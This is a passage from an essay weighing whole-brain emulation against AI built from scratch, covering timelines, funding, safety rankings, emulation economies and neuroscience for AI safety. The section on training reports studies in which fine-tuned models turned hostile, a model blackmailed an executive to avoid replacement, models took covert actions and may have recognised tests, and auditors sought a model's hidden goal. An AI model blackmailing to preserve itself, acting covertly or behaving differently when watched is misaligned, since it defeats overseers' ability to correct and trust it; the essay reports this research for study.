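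Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's internal trends that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from trends is risky, but even if this happens ten years later than Todd projects, from-scratch AI would reach that point before the earliest date Schons gives for a human emulation.

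Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' research abilities were also becoming harder to measure. That makes it difficult to say when AI becomes human-level. Bostrom's definition of human-level AI covers most human jobs, including physical ones, but METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers. From-scratch AI may therefore fall short of the definition for some time, but neither brain-based route has produced a system that can do any human job.

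### Staff and money

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the field is also short of money. By the memo's estimates, it receives in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while global spending on AI research and development is $100 billion to $200 billion. If emulation receives $30 million, AI receives at least 3,000 times as much.

A sudden large donation would not close the gap quickly. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, but training researchers and building laboratories takes years. The memo predicts almost no benefit from such a donation if human-level AI is less than five years away.

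AI attracts more funding than emulation partly because investors pay for products that people already use, so the gap doesn't prove that emulation is the harder problem. But to overtake AI, emulation would need both a scientific breakthrough and a huge change in investment.

### How advanced AI could speed up emulation

Advanced AI could do much of the work that now holds emulation back. It could trace and proofread neurons very cheaply, choose more informative experiments and write faster simulations of synapses. PATHFINDER, a specialised program, already offers large savings on proofreading.

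Schons doubts that such gains would multiply through the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If physical work takes up half of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous with AI would only halve the project's length.

The memo applies this reasoning to an extreme case in which superintelligent AI removes every obstacle that thinking can remove, and finds that three stages still remain.

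| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation alone takes several weeks |

The shortest estimate for the first stage assumes that simulations replace most physical experiments. Researchers would then need only two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and another to check them. Without good simulations, they would need three or four.

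The three stages take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, so it must assume a little overlap, and its author thinks over a year is more realistic. A careful team might also test the method on monkeys before killing a person to scan their brain. Slow-developing behaviour would be especially hard to check, because researchers would need months of observations of living animals for comparison.

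The scanning stage looks optimistic for another reason. With the fast microscopes that engineers have yet to build, a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in three months would require

16,000 / 0.25 = 64,000 microscopes

at a cost of $11 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers would have to expand production more than a hundredfold while the earlier stages were under way, and several rounds of protein labelling would require even more machines.

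A superintelligence might invent a better method, but this would only shorten the delay between advanced AI and emulation, so emulation still wouldn't come first. The memo's author doubts that it would find one, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, and no known channel could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. He admits that he hasn't looked very hard for alternatives. Simpler methods might also be enough for a less exact copy.

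### Brain research as a hedge

Koene (2024) argues in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* that brain research is worth pursuing in case from-scratch AI stalls. He starts from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently programs use it. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. Growth would then slow sharply because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion.

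Koene argues that if AI is still not human-level by then, further scaling will cost too much to be worthwhile and developers will need new ideas. The brain is an obvious place to look for them. He favours emulating whole brains over studying single areas because intelligence may depend on how several algorithms work together. A working emulation would let researchers trace a thought through its circuits from beginning to end.

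This hedge relies more on brain-derived AI than on emulation as a finished product, since Koene wants ideas that developers can use. Researchers would have to start years before a stall to have useful results when it came, so he wanted the work to begin early.

The stall had not happened by December 2026. METR's researchers found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and according to Lorica they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. They were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. This weakens Koene's argument in a second way, because AI systems are now helping to produce the kind of new ideas he thought might have to come from the brain.

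However, the slowdown Aschenbrenner described would not start until the early 2030s, so two years of rapid progress can't rule it out. Koene's case would be much stronger if AI progress fell back to its 2024 pace while spending kept rising, and if AI systems themselves failed to find a way past the slowdown.

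## Which route would be safest to have first?

A faithful copy of a decent, cautious person would probably be the safest human-level machine to have first. But trying to make one could be more dangerous than building AI from scratch, because the attempt might instead produce a damaged mind or an AI derived from the brain.

### Bostrom's ranking

In 2014 Bostrom judged brain-derived AI the most dangerous of the three routes. He was less sure about the other two, though Eth reads him as leaning towards from-scratch AI. His main concern was the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a machine far more capable than people still does what they want.

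*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of this part of Bostrom's book, lists three possible advantages of emulation: people already know roughly what human minds can do, an emulation would inherit human motives, and its abilities might grow slowly enough for people to react. Bostrom doubted all three. Psychologists know how ordinary people behave, but not how people would behave after engineers had altered their brains to make them cleverer. Human motives can also be selfish and cruel. And slower growth would give rival groups time to catch up, which he thought might be worse than having one group in charge.

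From-scratch AI has no human motives by default, but careful programmers could in principle design it to be understandable. Brain-derived AI may have neither human motives nor an understandable design. Engineers can copy a useful piece of brain circuitry without fully understanding why it works, so they may be unable to predict what the finished machine will do. The machine will lack human motives unless they also copy whatever makes people care about one another.

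*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

### Eth's J-curve

Eth graphed the ranking, with expected safety on the vertical axis and similarity to the human brain on the horizontal. From-scratch AI is on the left, brain-derived AI in the middle and emulation on the right.

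The curve is J-shaped because it combines two effects. Machines that are more like brains are messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values, which lowers safety steadily from left to right. Machines that are very like brains also have human values such as compassion, which raises safety sharply near the right-hand end. As a result, safety drops between from-scratch AI and brain-derived AI, then climbs to its highest point at emulation.

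The graph illustrates an argument and contains no data. Its shape depends on the assumption that human values appear only in a machine that closely resembles a whole brain. If Byrnes's steering subsystem produces people's social instincts, engineers might be able to include those instincts in brain-derived AI, and the dip in the middle would be shallower. But they would need to understand the part of the brain he is least confident about.

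The steep climb on the right is also a problem for emulation, because a nearly successful copy would sit just short of the top and might be much less safe than a perfect one. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that he expected researchers to be able to make a "distorted human-ish mind" before a faithful copy.

### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom argues against having emulation first mainly because it would not be the last step. An emulation keeps the basic design of a human brain, which limits how far anyone can improve it. From-scratch AI has no such limit, so somebody would eventually build a stronger AI, and humanity would face a second dangerous transition. If from-scratch AI comes first, there may be only one transition, because a later emulation would be the weaker technology.

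Eth accepts that stronger AI would follow, and he expects that second transition to be much riskier than the first. But he argues that emulated people could make it safer than it would otherwise be, perhaps by enough to outweigh the added risk of creating them.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that building from-scratch AI first has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose that creating emulations has a 5% chance, and that building from-scratch AI afterwards, with their help, has a 10% chance. The total risk with emulation first is

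1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

so emulation is the better choice. It doesn't win automatically, though. To break even, the emulated people would have to reduce the risk of the second transition from 20% to about 15.8%.

Now suppose that an attempt at emulation has a 50% chance of producing brain-derived AI first, with a total risk of 30%. The risk of making the attempt is

(0.5 × 14.5%) + (0.5 × 30%) ≈ 22%

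| Choice | Invented risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| From-scratch AI first | 20% |
| Emulation first, if the attempt succeeds | 14.5% |
| Attempting emulation, with a 50% chance of brain-derived AI instead | about 22% |

The ranking has flipped, although emulation is as safe as before. With these risks, it flips once the chance of getting brain-derived AI passes about 35%. Bostrom and Eth could therefore agree on how safe emulations are and still disagree on whether to pursue them. Eth supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-derived AI more likely to come first.

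### How much could emulated people help?

Eth suggests copying people who are unusually intelligent and ethical, then having the copies work on the safety of stronger AI. The copies could think faster than biological researchers and give an AI much more feedback on its behaviour, which would help with methods that teach human values by example. He argues that if the copies couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

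In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon gives an example of how much the extra speed might help. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation and could run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up.

Salamon also points out that computers would seem to improve more slowly to emulated researchers, because faster chips would speed up the researchers too. The researchers could then more easily keep up with the AI programs they were testing.

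This looks far too optimistic for early emulations. They would probably run at no more than about five times human speed, so a four-year lead would provide only 20 years of thinking time. Faster hardware could change this, but a project would need it before its rivals caught up.

Speed could also make the second transition more dangerous. As Salamon says, if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated ones can design it faster. Emulated researchers would improve safety overall only if they spent enough of their time on it and nobody used other emulations to race ahead. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but was much less certain that anyone could make it come first.

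### Would an emulated person be safe?

Eth gives several reasons why even a bad emulation would be less dangerous than a bad from-scratch AI. The brain tolerates small errors, and psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. The world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence, and none has taken over. An emulation would also find it hard to improve itself quickly, because brains are messy.

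The effects of psychiatric drugs cast doubt on the claim about small errors. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules could pass a psychological test on its first day but become a different person over the following months.

The comparison with billions of existing people also leaves out copying. A person who wants power has to persuade or pay others to help, but an emulation could work with copies of itself. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* explains that if emulations were fast and easy to copy, a single one could become a vast population that biological humans would struggle to keep up with. The high cost of running early emulations would delay this but wouldn't prevent it once computing became cheap.

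Emulations might not improve slowly, either. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that the arrival of emulation might bring an unusually abrupt jump in progress. A brain model with one essential part missing may be almost useless, and adding that part could turn it into a capable worker that its owner can copy.

An emulation may not stay human for long, either. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, argues that owners would alter emulations to get more work out of them. For example, engineers could change what an emulation finds pleasant by changing the number of receptors on a simulated neuron. After enough changes, it would be closer to brain-derived AI than to a copy of a person. Owners could also make random changes and keep whichever versions scored best on a test, without knowing what else had changed.

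Eth replies that emulated people would avoid changes that turned them into someone they didn't want to be. That is plausible if they control their own software, but their reluctance wouldn't prevent such changes if someone else controls it.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

A central question in Hanson's *The Age of Em* is who would own and run emulations. In his scenario, a company can copy its best worker as many times as it likes. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, there is a reason to make another. The copies compete for jobs and push wages down until they barely cover the cost of computing. As an invented example, if an emulation cost $1 an hour to run, its wage would fall towards $1, even if a human with the same skills had once earned $50.

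Biological humans could not live on such wages. Some would live on income from investments in the emulation economy, and anyone without investments would depend on others. According to Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise emulations' pay but expects places with such laws to lose business. Employers would also have a strong incentive to run hidden copies.

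Employers in this economy would choose emulations for profit, which, as Eth acknowledges, undermines his hope that people would choose them for their ethics. He also notes that Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and, on weaker evidence, more trustworthy and law-abiding. Those traits would help them build stronger AI safely, but fierce competition could lead their employers to skip safety work that takes time or money.

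Hanson's scenario also depends on cheap emulations and a long period without other human-level AI. Early emulations would cost far more than human professionals, and AI built from scratch is well ahead of emulation, so his scenario is now a better guide to how copying would affect a labour market than to what will probably happen.

### Copies, power and computer security

Copying could concentrate political power as well as wealth. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and at its best, start a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks under an hour. Groups willing to work this way would outcompete emulations that wanted to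 survive.

A government could use the same method to staff its army and police with loyal emulations. It could test one emulation thoroughly, deploy copies of it, and replace each copy before its views had time to change. If computing were cheap enough, it could also assign a copy to watch each resident.

Shulman thinks such a system could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. It could also help rival countries trust each other, because joint teams of copies from both sides could inspect weapons sites and then return to their saved states, taking no secrets home. But a country made up of replaceable copies might be more willing to start a war, because it could lose 90% of its members and make more.

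Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if that power is easy to steal, presumably because a thief could run a private workforce or army on other people's machines. They tentatively favour researchers publishing their methods, but warn that openness could increase the danger if computers can't be made secure.

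They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Computing power would still tightly limit emulation in 2026, but far more may be available if the first emulation arrives in the 2040s or later.

They suggest, less strongly, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If Byrnes is right that understanding will come first, research is heading towards what may be the less safe order.

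### What people might owe to emulations

Many of these safety measures would be terrible to do to a person. If emulations are conscious, deleting a copy after an hour's work might be killing someone, and resetting it would erase part of its life. Philosophers disagree on this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person would survive, and slightly fewer that the person would die.

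Sandberg has written about the harm possible even before anyone successfully copies a person. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on his paper, which covers emulations of animals as well as people. He recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental life as the original and treating it accordingly. Researchers would then have to worry about pain in a simulated mouse, and about every faulty human version they ran while correcting errors.

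Legal rights would solve only part of the problem. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg says that emulations might have rights and still have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. New questions would also arise, such as whether an emulation has a right to run at normal human speed.

Adam Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that efforts to keep AI under control can conflict with treating it well, and use emulations as a test case. Testing, confining and altering an emulation might protect everyone else, but few people would accept doing the same to an innocent human. Emulation therefore looks less attractive if its safety depends on such measures. A copy that people could trust without them would avoid most of the conflict.

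### How training changes the ranking

Bostrom's case for from-scratch AI relied on programmers designing it to be understandable. Today's developers train their models instead, and nobody fully understands the billions of parameters that result. His main objection to brain-derived AI, that engineers could build it without understanding it, now applies to from-scratch AI too.

But training on human writing has brought an advantage that the original ranking left out. Eth asked how anyone could explicitly define fairness or happiness for a machine, and called the task Herculean. Language models can discuss whether a decision is fair without an explicit definition, because they have learned how people use the word. Developers still have to make models act on what they have learned, because a model can correctly predict what people would object to and do it anyway.

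Experiments since 2025 show that good behaviour can be fragile. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It didn't do this when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The problem was apparently what the examples implied about the model's character, not the code itself.

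In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI found part of the cause inside such models. An internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters had become more active, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by changing the pattern's strength. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage.

Models can also misbehave without any harmful training. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models in a fictional company, where each one learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so this figure doesn't estimate how often blackmail would happen in normal use. The test does show that a model that learns human values from text, which also includes descriptions of blackmail, doesn't necessarily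 act on those values.

Training can greatly reduce such behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against acting covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, so the true reduction could be smaller.

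Developers can also look for bad motives directly. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Such inspection would also work on emulations, since engineers could record every simulated neuron, but researchers have years of practice with language models and none with emulated people.

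These results make from-scratch AI look messier than Bostrom hoped but easier to correct than Eth feared. They also show that the J-curve needs more than one axis. A language model is structured very differently from a brain, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human behaviour recorded in text. Brain-derived AI could learn from the same text, so it need not be as alien as the original ranking implied. Brain-derived AI probably still belongs last, because its builders would be starting with a less familiar system and might leave out social instincts.

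Whether emulation should come first depends on how dangerous trained AI is. In the invented example, successful emulation reduced the total risk from 20% to 14.5%. If better training halved both from-scratch risks, to 10% without emulations and 5% with their help, emulation would reduce the total only from 10% to 9.75%. If both risks were twice as high as in the original example, emulation would reduce the total from 40% to 24%. This fits the point in *Superintelligence 27* that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem.

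## Should brain research be sped up for the sake of AI safety?

Only some brain research seems worth speeding up for the sake of AI safety. The case is strongest for mapping the circuits behind innate social motives and weakest for studying the brain's learning rules, because that work is the most likely to help someone build more powerful AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts total spending on neuroscience at about $30 billion a year, mostly on disease, so the value of a safety funder's grant depends on what it would change beyond what is already funded.

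### The case against emulation research

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that trying to emulate a human brain does harm unless the project succeeds completely. The critic accepts that a true emulation would be valuable, because it would be a person with human values who could improve their own abilities and perhaps protect everyone from dangerous AI. But long before researchers had a working emulation, they would have accurate models of some neurons and circuits, and tools for making more. AI developers could take these partial models and fill the gaps with machine learning.

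Filling the gaps this way would make the copies less human, because it is much easier to train a model to be useful than to be like a person. A developer who didn't know how neurons change over hours could substitute any learning method that worked. The result might behave like a human for thirty seconds and then gradually stop doing so. The critic therefore expects harm from any project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem. The work would also be hard to keep secret, because it would take many people many years.

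A project could avoid this danger by leaving out the learning rules, but its emulation would then be unable to learn. The critic thinks it would be about as useful as language models, which already exist.

The critic allows some exceptions. Partial copies may be harder to exploit than they seem, and mapping the brain's connections may not be dangerous, because it may reveal too little about how the brain learns. Another group might also find the brain's learning algorithm first, in which case an emulation project would add little danger and could reasonably be sped up. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is already looking for that algorithm.

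One commenter replied that AI companies don't need the brain to improve their models. The commenter argued that a government ban on AI research would stop anyone from exploiting partial copies of the brain, and that without a ban the companies would build superhuman AI anyway. The critic answered that a ban would be harder to maintain if emulation research kept producing new algorithms. The critic added that supporters expect emulations to do things AI can't. If the brain has such abilities, developers could use them in AI before the emulation was finished.

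That last point applies only to people who want emulations for their abilities, since an emulation no cleverer than existing AI could still be worth having because people trusted it. The weakest premise is that developers would gain much from partial copies. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, which the critic attributes to how little of the brain can be emulated so far. That may be right, but AI built from scratch has improved so much that there may also be less left to borrow from the brain.

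### Byrnes's case for wiring maps

Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate human brains would probably do harm, but he has argued since 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, is an exception. He wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem, which supplies the brain's innate drives, before they understand the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, engineers would have a powerful learning algorithm without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

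He expects wiring maps to help mostly with understanding the drives. A map of the cortex largely records what one animal has learned, and researchers already have thousands of papers on cortical circuits. Genes specify much more of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map of those regions shows more of the brain's innate design.

Byrnes estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that laboratories carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Progress is also uneven. Obesity research has funded detailed work on hunger circuits, but circuits with no obvious link to a well-studied disease get much less attention.

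The critic still argued that even a published mouse map would make partial emulations easier to build, since somebody could multiply the size of the mouse's cortex in software and train the result. Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would add much to what smaller studies have already found about the cortex. The two also disagree about how much risk to accept. The critic mainly wants to delay advanced AI, while Byrnes would accept a small chance of bringing it forward in return for a better chance of making it safe.

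A funder could reduce the disagreement by mapping the steering regions first. Only about one billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping costs will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a whole human brain would cost $86 billion, and mapping everything outside the cortex and cerebellum about $1 billion. The smaller map would probably cost more than that, because most neurons in the cerebellum are unusually small and cheap to map, which lowers the average. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that barcoded neurons could bring the cost of a whole human map below $1 billion within ten years, though one co-author works at E11 Bio, which develops such barcodes.

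### What would show that Byrnes is wrong?

Byrnes's case would fail if wiring revealed little about innate drives. One of his own examples gives some reason to worry, because a wiring diagram alone would miss the drifting chemicals that synchronise the oxytocin neurons. He would like maps to include these chemicals and their receptors. Researchers could test whether such maps are enough by mapping a mouse's hypothalamus, using the map to predict, for example, which unstudied neurons control parenting, and then activating those neurons. If these predictions were no better than ones based on existing anatomy, there would be little reason to pay for a human map.

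His case would also be much weaker if an AI developer improved a model using a learning principle first found in a large wiring map. So far, the fly map's clearest successes have been with innate behaviour, such as feeding and grooming, which mildly supports his view.

A bigger problem is that brain research may come too late. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s. He has since written of a basic human map in 2040, or even 2050 or later, and researchers might then need years to interpret it. AI built from scratch could become superhuman long before that. Even if it didn't, researchers would still have to show that drives taken from a brain improve the behaviour of a machine with a very different design.

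### What would $100 million achieve?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates what an extra $100 million for emulation would achieve if funders spent it before AGI arrives. Its author assumes that emulation will come after AGI and starts with how much sooner the money would bring emulation.

If AGI is ten years away, the author expects the emulation field to spend about $600 million by then, and all that work to save two months once AGI arrives. An extra $100 million would be about 15% of the total, so it would save 0.3 months, or nine days. The saving is similar if AGI is three or five years away, and smaller if it is twenty. The saving is small because advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work. The author thinks the slowest step, finding out how neurons respond and change, can barely begin without that AI.

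The next step depends on a pause in AI development. Emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to compete with AI, so the author expects them to matter only if governments stop further AI development while researchers finish the work. If the pause is permanent, nine days make no difference. They also make no difference if it ends long before the emulations are ready. They matter only if the pause would have ended during those nine days. If the pause has a constant monthly risk h of ending, emulation takes T months and the money saves Δ months, the probability of this is about

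hΔe^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the probability peaks at about 0.9%, when h is 1/12. The author lowers this to 0.3% because a real pause is unlikely to have the ideal length.

The remaining numbers are guesses. The author gives emulations a 10% chance of being useful for safety, and gives a pause a 10% chance if they are. If both happen, having emulations in time reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The total reduction is

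0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶

or three in a million for $100 million. Changing one or two of the inputs shows how much depends on them.

| Change to the assumptions | Reduction in risk from $100 million |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million |
| The money saves 3 months instead of 0.3 | 30 in a million |
| Emulations have a 50% chance of being useful | 15 in a million |
| Emulations have a 50% chance of being useful, and a pause is 50% likely | 75 in a million |
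| Emulations reduce the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10 | 0.3 in a million |

Smaller grants look more cost-effective. The author estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half the benefit for a tenth of the money.

The same $100 million would also bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. The author calls this negligible, but it is large compared with the benefit. Suppose an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then add

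0.01 × 0.8 / 365 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵

or 22 in a million, about seven times the benefit. The two effects cancel out if a year of preparation is worth only 0.14 percentage points. So the author's own figures could easily support the critic's conclusion that emulation research does more harm than good. They are shaky figures, however, particularly the 0.8 days, which rests on a guess about how much neuroscience contributes to AI.

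The calculation counts only finished emulations, so it also leaves out the benefit that interests Byrnes, which is lessons about reward and motivation. Its author accepts that any such lessons would be available long before an emulation was finished. The calculation is therefore a reason not to fund emulation for its own sake, but it hardly counts against mapping the hypothalamus. It also gives safety funders a second reason to avoid research on learning rules, which would be the most valuable preparation for emulation but the least likely to produce results in time.

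### Learning from the brain without copying it

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap, evaluates eight ways to use neuroscience to make AI safer. Most involve copying selected features of human minds, such as reliable perception and cooperation, while leaving out people's prejudices and violence. The roadmap favours methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable.

One proposal is to work out what the brain finds rewarding by running temporal-difference learning backwards. Researchers who knew the learner's error δ and its estimates V of future reward could rearrange the equation to find the reward r:

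r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Dopamine neurons appear to signal the reward prediction error δ, so recordings from them might reveal the reward r. This would be hard in practice because different dopamine neurons carry different signals and the reward itself keeps changing. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once they have drunk enough.

Songbirds show how an animal can also learn what to value. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song sounds better than expected. People may acquire some of their values in a similar way. But according to the roadmap, researchers understand rewards such as food much better than social rewards such as affection and parental care.

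Comparing AI models with brain recordings has not identified the brain's goals either. Across nine sets of recordings from the visual system, models' scores for matching the brain barely changed for six years. In one language study, a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the brain and the model are learning to do the same thing.

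Neuroscience has already helped with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. AI researchers measure what makes an artificial neuron respond and disable parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists do with brains. These methods need no new brain data, so they are cheap and add little to the risks the critic describes. The roadmap acknowledges that AI researchers may already have adopted most of the useful methods.

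Newer proposals vary in how directly they address safety. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who also worked on the roadmap, suggests that AI developers could draw on the instincts that lead social animals to cooperate and share. This fits well with Byrnes's priorities. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes making AI safer and easier to interpret by adding actions, reusable building blocks for complex ideas, and memories of particular events. These features would also make AI more capable, so they are harder to justify on safety grounds alone.

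Better recording tools raise the same difficulty, because scientists could use them to study either social rewards or learning rules. According to the roadmap, the number of neurons that electrodes can record doubles every 5.2 years, and enough funding could shorten that to two years. The number would then grow 32-fold over a decade instead of fourfold. The roadmap also cites a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for the computing power used in AI, or more than 4,000-fold growth over the same decade. A safety funder therefore has more reason to pay for particular experiments than to hope that neuroscience as a whole will catch up.

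### Could interfaces help people keep pace with AI?

*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast links between brains and computers might arrive long before emulations and could help with alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A more ambitious hope is that such links would let people keep pace with AI.

Today's interfaces are no faster than a keyboard. The implant user who typed 22 words a minute produced at most about 11 bits a second, and the typing that Meta decoded from outside the head carried at most 12. A link a hundred times faster would allow 2,200 words a minute, but only if the user could think of words that quickly.

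Information coming back from the AI meets a similar limit. If 100 copies of an AI each wrote a 2,000-word report every hour, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to read an hour's output. No existing device can deliver even one sentence of it through the skull, and delivering text faster would not help people understand it faster. The critic of emulation research would accept some added risk from interfaces if they could make people more intelligent, but doesn't see how they would.

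Interfaces could still help in smaller ways, for example by showing developers how people react to an AI's answers. Developers would have to show that this worked better than asking people how they react.

### What medicine already pays for

Medicine is a much better reason than AI safety to build interfaces, because its benefits don't depend on any forecast about AI. Implants already let paralysed people communicate, and magnetic stimulation has relieved depression that other treatments had not. Wiring maps and better recordings could help explain how brain diseases develop, and many scientists would want them simply to understand how brains work.

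They also mean that much of this research will continue without money from safety funders. AI safety grants would add more by supporting work that medical funders have less reason to pay for, such as labelling the signalling chemicals in a map of the hypothalamus or testing which neurons there make an animal care for its young.
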